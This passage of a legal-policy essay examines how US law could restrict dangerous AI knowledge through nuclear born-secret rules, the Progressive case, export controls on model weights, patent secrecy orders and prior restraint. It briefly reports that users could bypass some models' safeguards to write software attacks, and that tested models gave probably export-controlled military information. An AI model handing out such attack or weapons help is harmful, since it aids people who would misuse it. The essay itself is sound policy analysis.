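An evaluation that prosecutors commissioned after the disclosure could help to prove harm, but not what the defendant had known. If she had read an evaluation before the disclosure, it could help to prove both, which gives laboratories another reason not to run one.

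Congress could try to avoid some of these arguments by writing a number into the law, as legislatures do for alcohol in a driver's blood. A fixed threshold would remove one of the two uncertainties that troubled Scalia in Johnson's case, since jurors would no longer have to decide how much risk is too much. But it would give fair notice only to people who could find out in advance whether they were over it. Drivers can count their drinks or buy a breath tester, but a doctoral student cannot run a laboratory experiment with 153 people before posting a paper. She could use an automated set of questions instead, but Hong and colleagues ran their experiment because models were already scoring well on such questions and nobody knew whether this helped people doing laboratory work.

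## Nuclear secrets, which the law defines by subject matter

Congress avoided most of these arguments about harm when it wrote the law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, lists a few subjects and makes all information about them secret unless officials release it. Nobody has to show that a particular document is dangerous, or that anyone has kept it hidden. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it.

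The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that officials add to the list. "Design" covers the research behind a drawing as well as the drawing. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

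A classification officer therefore identifies Restricted Data in a document rather than creating it by stamping the page. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 Act, said that the new Atomic Energy Commission "can only reduce" the scope of the crime. That is nearly true, but officials expand two of the three subjects when they name a new special nuclear material. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, they may also return to the Restricted Data category some weapon-design data that they had moved into the ordinary classification system. The Department of Energy now has the Commission's secrecy powers, but only Congress can add a fourth subject.

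### Why Congress gave up on the Espionage Act

The War Department's first bill, in October 1945, would have let a commission write its own secrecy rules. Scientists feared that the rules would keep expanding, and their lobbying killed the bill. McMahon's first draft, in December, let anyone share "basic scientific information" and restricted only "related technical information". Anything classified would have come under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein compares this to how governments treat tanks, where everyone may know what a tank is but the details of a particular model are secret.

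The military objected that the Espionage Act, whose leak provisions did not yet contain the word "information", did not protect information as such. Officers also doubted that anyone could separate science from its applications. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, quotes a Senate witness who said that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. McMahon's committee then replaced the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information with one on the "control" of information, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

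The 1946 Act allowed officials to release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", a hard test for any fact about a bomb to pass. *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* (Relyea, 1980–81) explains that by 1954 companies wanted to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civil nuclear technology with other countries. Congress changed the standard to "undue risk" and told officials to keep reviewing what they could release. An official applying the new standard may accept some danger in return for scientific or industrial progress, which Morison's jurors could not do.

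### What a jury would still decide

To convict under the Act's main offence, section 2274 of title 42, a prosecutor would have to prove that the item contained Restricted Data and that the defendant disclosed it either intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that it "will be utilized" to do so. The U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for intent and ten years for reason to believe. "Will" is stricter than the Espionage Act's leak provisions, which require only that bare information "could" be used harmfully. *Receipt of Restricted Data*, the U.S. Code section on acquiring the data, requires actual intent, so someone who collects bomb designs out of curiosity does not commit that offence.

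Jurors would not have to decide whether the data was closely held or potentially damaging. James Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government need not even show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Whether a drawing concerns the design of an atomic weapon is mostly a technical question, and experts would agree about it more often than about harm. Jurors would still consider harm when judging the defendant's state of mind, because it is difficult to believe that a sketch will help a foreign nation if it is useless or already widely available in libraries.

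This is largely theoretical for private citizens. Wellerstein writes that officials have used born secrecy to persuade people to comply rather than to punish them. Prosecutors charged even the atomic spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg under the Espionage Act. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies of an issue at the Commission's request because of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment when the Commission asked. By Quist's account, the government had gone to court only once against a private party who refused.

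### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wanted to show that the design of the hydrogen bomb was barely a secret. He worked it out from published sources and interviews, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

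Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, barred publication of the technical passages on 26 March. His order was a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published, and he believed it was the first against a publication in American history. He offered a panel of five mediators as an alternative, but the two sides did not both accept.

The government conceded that some of Morland's information was public, but argued that facts from open sources can become secret when someone puts them together in a revealing way. Judge Hand had decided almost the reverse in Heine's case, holding that sifting and condensing public material did not make it criminal to pass on. Warren accepted much of the government's argument. He concluded that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he thought Morland had needed skill to recognise which facts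 mattered.

On harm, Warren admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, since building one also takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation "by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions that nobody else noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the idea was harder to find than Morland claimed.

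The experts disagreed. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, swore that the design was not in the public literature. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, became the defence's main witness. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would only produce more opinions. He settled the matter by comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

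The government's case then weakened. Two official reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to print their own guesses. In June, in a second opinion also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren refused to lift his order. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He dismissed the press articles as speculation.

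On 16 September a small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described essentially the same design. The government dropped the case the next day. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October without ruling on them. The article came out in November. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told *The Harvard Crimson* that the magazine had spent $150,000 on lawyers.

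Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. The precedent is weak, because a trial judge's preliminary order binds no other court. Wellerstein also reports that the appeal judges seemed to lean towards the view that born secrecy might be unconstitutional.

### Whether an idea caused harm

Warren decided the case on written statements, without a jury, and needed only to find that the government was reasonably likely to win. The evidence would have looked much weaker to jurors who had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Wellerstein describes the difficulty as a long causal chain from a private person's guess about how a weapon works to a possible catastrophe, with an assumption at every link. A country would have to read the article, believe it, have the industry to use it, and save its own scientists time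 by doing so.

It is still unclear whether Morland's article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb. India said that it tested one in 1998, and North Korea said the same in 2017. No public evidence connects either test to the article, but a weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose its sources. If nobody can measure the article's effect after nearly half a century, a jury could not have predicted it in 1979.

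Warren's comparison of mistakes avoids the problem by relying mostly on the size of the possible disaster. It is a reasonable way to decide whether to delay an article for a few months, but a poor test for a crime, because even a very small chance of helping someone is enough if the feared outcome is terrible. People who believe that AI could cause human extinction could use it to justify restricting almost any improvement in training. They would also have less evidence to show a judge than the government had in 1979, because AI experts disagree about whether the disaster is possible at all, while everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does.

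Readers learned from the lawsuit that Morland was right. Until the government objected, he was an amateur with a theory. His version is now the standard public account of how the bomb works. An official who tried to suppress a paper on training methods would similarly tell every competitor which of the thousands of papers published that year deserved attention.

### How the two designs compare

A scientist drawing a bomb knows that she is working on a restricted subject, even if she has never met an official. Warren readily found that the Act was not vague as it applied to Morland. The scientist would find it harder to learn which facts officials have released. The Act provides for classification guides, but they are for people inside the atomic energy programme. An outsider cannot rely on common sense either, because "all data", taken literally, includes a fact in an encyclopaedia that no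 official has formally declassified. By contrast, the Espionage Act's general phrase gives little warning of which subjects it covers, but judges have limited it so that a person who repeats what the government has published is safe.

The nuclear law is hardest on private inventors. Ordinary classification rules exempt most private research, as they did in 1980, when the House Committee on Government Operations examined them in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. The Atomic Energy Act has no such exemption. An inventor can lawfully discover Restricted Data through her own research, but Quist notes that she might have no right to keep it because she lacks a clearance.

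In practice the department has softened this. Since 1998 its regulations have required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to decide personally, and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Under the regulations, officials also should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, though Quist questions whether the Act permits that. An official therefore reviews a private inventor's information and tells the inventor the result, a step that born secrecy was supposed to make unnecessary. Businesses can also apply for permits to use some Restricted Data, once their staff have passed a security investigation.

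The two laws also differ in how protection ends. A jury applying the Espionage Act asks whether information was still secret and, in some courts, still potentially harmful on the day of disclosure, so old secrets lose protection without anyone having to act. Restricted Data stays protected until an official releases it. Releases are hard to undo. Between 1955 and 1978 officials declassified a great deal of nuclear information to encourage the power industry, and some of it turned out to help other countries make progress towards a bomb. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress had to create a new category so that the Department of Energy could again control some of what it had released.

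Both problems would arise with AI. Training methods spread quickly, so a list of forbidden subjects would soon cover a lot of ordinary knowledge unless a large staff kept removing items from it. And if later models made a released method dangerous, nobody could make it secret again.

### Whether AI has a boundary like this

Mark and Scher describe chips as the fissile material of the future and advances in algorithms as the nuclear science. The first comparison is fairly good, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count. The second is weaker, because it leaves out who was doing the science. In 1946 the government owned the laboratories, the uranium and nearly all the secrets, so making everything secret mostly preserved an existing arrangement. AI research developed in universities and private companies that published much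 of it, and a law that made it all secret would have to end that practice.

AI is also a much broader subject. A law covering "all data concerning" the training of neural networks would apply to spam filters, hearing aids and undergraduate courses. The Act keeps its first subject narrow by defining an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is to be a weapon, or to help develop or test one. If Congress borrowed those words, it could restrict a model that a company had built to attack computer networks. But the law would not cover a general-purpose model that was better at the same attacks, because that model's principal purpose would be to answer email and write software.

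A more promising precedent is an exception to born secrecy. Under rules that date from 1967 and 1972, scientists may work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, the step that turns natural uranium into bomb material. The research becomes secret only when it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. An AI law could similarly leave research unrestricted until someone showed that a method worked above a certain scale, or gave a model a listed dangerous ability. The researcher who ran the decisive experiment would know that her work had become restricted.

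The rule would work less well for AI than for uranium. Practical quantities of enriched uranium have few uses, and a physicist can estimate how much a process will yield. An AI method that works at a large scale will usually work for both hospitals and hackers. A student who published a small experiment would not break the rule, even if a company with a hundred thousand chips later discovered what her idea could do.

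### AI models that contain nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models because of the nuclear weapons information they can provide. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argue that a model which explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has only combined public sources. They add that if a company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If it publishes the weights, which it cannot take back, and anyone can extract nuclear data from them, the weights themselves may be born secret.

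The Act supports part of this, since a working bomb design would be Restricted Data even if a chatbot wrote it. A model that only repeated declassified physics would disclose nothing restricted. The Act does not say whether the data must be correct, which matters because language models produce errors that sound confident. Jurors would probably not believe that an unworkable design would help a foreign nation. But a government expert who explained in court what was wrong with the design would reveal part of a correct one.

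The Act makes data secret, not models, so the claim about weights is better argued under section 2274, which covers "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". That argument fits a model that memorised a secret document during training better than one that has only learned enough physics to work out a design when asked. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. Before he did so, he was able to produce Restricted Data but did not yet possess any, and nobody would have said that his physics education was itself a secret. A prosecutor would have to prove whether a particular answer was stored in the model or worked out on the spot, which may be impossible to tell from the weights.

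A prosecutor would also need a human or corporate defendant with the required state of mind. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own warnings could be used to prove it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2024 that its models were coming closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They add that Warren, having found the article dangerous, seemed to assume the editors had reason to believe publication would cause harm. But before the lawsuit, officials had twice told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and would help other nations. A general warning about future models is much weaker evidence that a company believed particular data "will be utilized" against the United States. A company that released a model's weights after the Department of Energy had tested the model and objected would be in much the same position as *The Progressive*.

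Zhang and Henderson therefore overstate the risk when they see a "high chance" of liability for answers pieced together from public sources. The only court to consider anything similar was deciding whether to delay a magazine article, and the government abandoned that case before an appeal court could review it. Zhang and Henderson's practical advice is sounder. They want the government to set clear thresholds and offer smaller developers a way to have their models tested before release. These steps would give developers the individual warning that the department already gives private inventors.

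Even if this reading of the law is right, the Act would cover only a small part of the knowledge in a powerful model. A developer could try to take a model outside the Act by removing nuclear weapons information from its training data. If that worked, the Act would no longer stop the developer from publishing the weights, however much knowledge the model contained about making pathogens or breaking into computer networks.

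## Export controls, patent secrecy orders and the exemption for open research

Congress fixed the subjects of nuclear secrecy in a statute, but it lets the Commerce Department decide which technologies need an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list, often defines entries by measurements such as speed or purity, and can add entries without a new law. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, exclude most information that people have published or intend to publish. In January 2025 BIS applied this approach to AI by adding the weights of the most advanced models to the list.

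### From an item to a licence

The regulations cover information as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the statute's definition of "technology" as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product or software. The regulations instead use "required", defined as the part of the know-how that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. Suppose exporters need a licence for any chip that runs at 400 megahertz or more. If three production techniques produce chips that run at 399 megahertz and two others take them past 400, only those two are required technology.

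A similar rule for AI would separate the knowledge that makes a dangerous ability possible from everything else an engineer knows. It would be hard to apply to training methods, because their effects multiply. If a model depends on ten improvements and removing any one would put it below the threshold, there is no good reason to single out one as peculiarly responsible.

The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number. BIS gave model weights the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99, and can go to most countries without a licence unless the recipient or intended use is prohibited. An exporter who cannot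 tell which entry applies can ask BIS for a ruling before sending anything, but could not get a jury's verdict in advance.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A manager in California who explains a listed method to a Chinese engineer in the same office may need the same licence as if she had emailed it to Beijing. American permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

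Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The jury decides whether the technology matches an entry on the control list, but not whether it should have been listed. For example, J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, was tried under the State Department's parallel rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). He had let graduate students from China and Iran work with data from an Air Force project on plasma devices for drones, although the university's export control officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the ITAR list.

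### Published information and fundamental research

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. In the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the exclusion also covers manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers for publication or presentation.

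Section 734.8 extends the exclusion to work not yet published. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results qualify if they come from fundamental research and their author intends to publish them. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, a guide for staff at a national laboratory in California, defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A rejected paper still qualifies, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Berkeley Lab warns its scientists that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or agree to keep certain nationalities off the team. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology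 that someone else supplies for the research.

The weapons rules have a narrower exemption for open research. According to Oklahoma State University, it covers basic and applied research, but the research loses protection when a university accepts limits on publication. The exemption applies only at American universities, so a private AI company could not rely on it.

Neither definition in the export regulations depends on how harmful the information is. If two companies discover the same listed method, and one keeps it for its products while the other drafts a paper, only the first needs a licence to explain it to a foreign employee. This is sensible for ordinary export controls, because a licence cannot keep a published method from a foreign government. The same rule would be perverse in a law about dangerous knowledge, because a company could escape the restriction by deciding to publish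 the method.

BIS still controls published material on two subjects. Some published encryption software remains under the regulations, a remnant of the controls that programmers fought in court in the 1990s. The regulations, as of the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, also cover files for making a firearm or its frame, even after someone has posted them online, if they are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. The firearm rule is a useful precedent for AI because it covers a file that a machine can turn directly into something dangerous, but not a book on gunsmithing. Model weights resemble the file, while a paper on training methods is closer to the book.

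### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 4E091 on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the entry by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help amateurs develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Ten thousand H100 chips working at 40 per cent of peak speed would need nine or ten months to perform that many. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code.

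Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS considered computing power a reasonable proxy for performance. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used a similar proxy. Computing power gives developers excellent notice because they can estimate it before training starts. They cannot estimate a test score that early, and a jury's later opinion about harm is even harder to predict.

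A fixed threshold for computing power is a weak measure of danger because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Developers find more efficient methods, many of them cheap to discover, and they can train a small model on a large model's answers. The threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, while covering some large models that pose no particular threat.

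According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold could therefore rise without any action by BIS, but BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower it. A Chinese company could in principle have freed American models from control by publishing a model trained with more operations. The exclusion has some logic, because a closed model adds little danger if anyone can download a better one. But the number of operations is a poor way to compare two models when one developer trains more efficiently than the other.

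Export controls could instead define the models they cover by what those models can do. The ENFORCE Act, a bill to expand BIS's powers over AI, covers systems that show, or "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objects that this might include face recognition software in airports. The bill's wording is closer to the real concern than a numerical threshold is, but BIS or a judge would have to decide what counts as high performance and what counts as a serious risk. The Supreme Court struck down the federal violent-felony clause in Johnson's case because of a similar double uncertainty.

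The entry also exempted all published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule would not inhibit anyone from publishing them. A developer who wanted to send closed weights to a foreign company faced a presumption that BIS would refuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but could publish the same weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. This criticism goes too far, because the rule would still have covered theft and private sales of the strongest closed models. The essay also quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" implies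 that the exemption was a judgement about the models of 2025 and not a principle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed no training algorithms. It came closest in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), whose security conditions required approved data centres abroad to guard "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as weights. The conditions also required a narrow, carefully reviewed interface wherever someone could otherwise copy the weights out within six months. They exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

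Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unpublished weights now probably count as EAR99, so a developer can send them to most countries without a licence.

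The November rule also sets a compute threshold, but for data centres. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the capacity of about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The government can check this threshold more easily than a limit on training, because chips are physical objects and the customer's headquarters is usually on record. The rule restricts the means of producing AI capability knowledge, but does not stop anyone sharing that knowledge once it exists.

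### The order to Anthropic

BIS can also restrict an unlisted technology by informing a company in writing that it needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed one before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown reports that another company had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that a second letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

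The letter gave Anthropic full notice because it named the products. Other companies could not tell from the letter which features of their own models might bring a similar one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could settle on technical thresholds and publish them in a temporary category of the control list, which would restore the main advantage of a list.

The order's legal basis was weak. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. It also treated use of a model as an export of the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or source code, so the company has released no technology. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The best counterargument is that foreign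 companies can train their own models on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the regulations do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

This reading of the regulations is persuasive, but it leaves a serious gap because a foreign army can get much of what it wants from a model without having the file. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American legal technology firm with Canadian developers sued over the order. The department lifted its restrictions a week after the firm sued.

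### Answers that contain controlled information

A model's answer might be an export even if access to the model is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both the weapons rules and the ordinary export rules define controlled information by its content, so an AI system's instructions for building a missile part are controlled just as an engineer's would be. The article describes how the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the weapons rules to test models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of military equipment, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were right.

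The article argues that the exclusion for published information often does not cover such answers, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contained, and because a reply to one user is not a publication. The argument about combining facts is weak under Judge Hand's reasoning about Heine's reports when an answer only condenses published facts.

Export control rules are easier to apply to technical documents than to chatbot conversations. Experts may need hours to classify a document, and they also need to know the recipient's nationality and location. A chatbot answers in seconds and has no reliable way to establish either. The *Just Security* article considers the company that runs a closed model to be the exporter, and notes that civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. Refusing every question near a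 controlled subject would make the product useless for much of engineering, so the article recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and taking account of what foreign models can already provide.

Broad rules can also obstruct safety work. According to an article in Lawfare, evaluators may need government permission even to discuss informally with a foreign colleague how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax. Many of the people qualified to run dangerous-capability tests are foreign nationals, so such rules could leave developers knowing less about their own models.

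### Directive 189 and the case for open research

The research exclusion grew out of a dispute about the Soviet Union. American officials believed that it was improving its weapons with Western technology, and in August 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, reported that autumn that open university research had contributed very little to the Soviet gains. It recommended restrictions short of classification only for a technology that met four conditions:

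- It was developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Access to it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was its only source, or shared it only with friendly countries whose controls were as strict.

In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made classification the only means of restricting federally funded fundamental research, except where a statute provided otherwise. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still policy, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010. Berkeley Lab still cites it in explaining the fundamental research exclusion. But a president could replace the directive without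 Congress, and it never covered research that companies fund themselves. Protection for that research comes from section 734.8, which BIS can amend.

Universities defend the directive because it gives them a clear boundary. A project is either classified, in which case it moves to a secure site with cleared staff, or open to any student. An intermediate category would force professors to check students' nationality before laboratory meetings, in departments where a large share of doctoral students come from abroad. Universities also argue that the country gains more from fast, open science than it loses when rivals read the results. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, examined concerns about Chinese influence on research. It recommended keeping the directive and warned against new intermediate controls on fundamental research. EFF, a digital rights group, similarly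 argues that restricting access to AI models would threaten free expression without making anyone safer.

On security grounds, the exclusion can be faulted for assuming a long delay between a scientific result and a weapon. In 1985 a foreign government that read a physics paper still needed years of engineering and a factory to build a weapon from it. An AI company can try a published training method on the day it appears, and anyone with enough chips can run published weights. Classification, the only control the directive provides, is also unavailable for most private AI research.

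The universities' argument, like the Manhattan Project veterans' case against secrecy, is much stronger for training algorithms than for weights. Corson's conditions separate the two better than the directive does. They might allow restrictions on the weights of an American model far ahead of its foreign rivals, but most training methods would fail the last condition because Chinese laboratories find and publish similar ones.

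### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep her work secret without classifying it or waiting for her to export it. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes a two-stage process. The Patent and Trademark Office first screens every application for sensitive subjects and sends the ones it selects to the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and other agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosing a private invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep it secret. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

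PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* explains that a secrecy order blocks a patent for a year and that the government can renew it. An inventor who wilfully disobeys the order risks two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, but no jury decides whether the invention is dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2017. The patent office had issued 132 new ones that year, including 39 "John Doe" orders on private inventions in which the government had no stake. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a total of 6,543 in fiscal 2025, with 18 John Doe orders that year. Most orders concern inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Federation of American Scientists reported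 in 2018 that the government had not released its current criteria, so a private inventor cannot check in advance whether her work is likely to receive an order.

The patent office has issued secrecy orders for cryptographic inventions several times. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device, and Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a voice scrambler. Both protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. In January 1987 the office sent an order to Adi Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on the method, and the order required them to warn Americans who knew of it not to disclose it. The government withdrew the order within days.

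An individual secrecy order has advantages over a general phrase like the Espionage Act's. The inventor knows exactly what she must not disclose, the restriction expires unless officials renew it, and she can claim payment for her loss. But secrecy orders apply only to people who seek patents. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public explanation of the invention, so a company that wants to hide a training method has no reason to apply. A researcher who wants everyone to use her method can post it online without applying.

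Congress could extend this kind of review to AI papers, but delay would be a greater obstacle than the number of papers. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that the patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, that around 50 end in a secrecy order, and that a former commissioner said only a few dozen employees handle the work. Patent applicants, however, expect to wait many months for a decision, while AI researchers often post a result within days of finishing it, partly because a competitor may be about to announce the same thing.

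## Punishing disclosure afterwards and forbidding publication beforehand

A patent secrecy order takes effect before the inventor publishes, but a jury gives its verdict only after prosecutors have charged someone. A researcher therefore cannot find out from a jury whether her paper is lawful before she posts it. If a jury convicts her two years later, people who wanted the method will already have copies.

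Section 793 also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so the FBI can arrest a spy before any disclosure, such as on the way to a meeting. This is little use against someone who can post a file from home in seconds. To stop publication, a government must get a court order or require people to ask permission first. Both are prior restraints, which American courts accept much less readily than punishment after the fact.

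### The Pentagon Papers and Justice White's warning

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Court struck it down by five votes to four, holding that the chief purpose of the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press was to prevent restraints before publication. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

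In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In a brief unsigned opinion, it held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying such an order, and each justice wrote separately. The best-known standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed an order only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher attribute these words to the whole Court, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. Fletcher (1999) noted this in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, where she treated Stewart's words as the test for national security cases.

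Most AI capability knowledge would fail this test. A training algorithm causes harm only after someone trains a model with it and someone misuses that model, so the damage is neither direct nor immediate. Working attack code for a flaw in hospital equipment might pass, at least until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can recall a file once it has spread, but the government would still have to prove that serious harm would surely follow.

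In *New York Times v. United States*, Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He still voted against an order forbidding it, partly because Congress had not authorised such orders and partly because much of the damage had already happened. He also thought that a decision under the government's proposed standard, "grave and irreparable" injury, would give other courts little guidance, since the documents would stay sealed. A ruling about an unpublished AI method would give them little guidance for the same reason.

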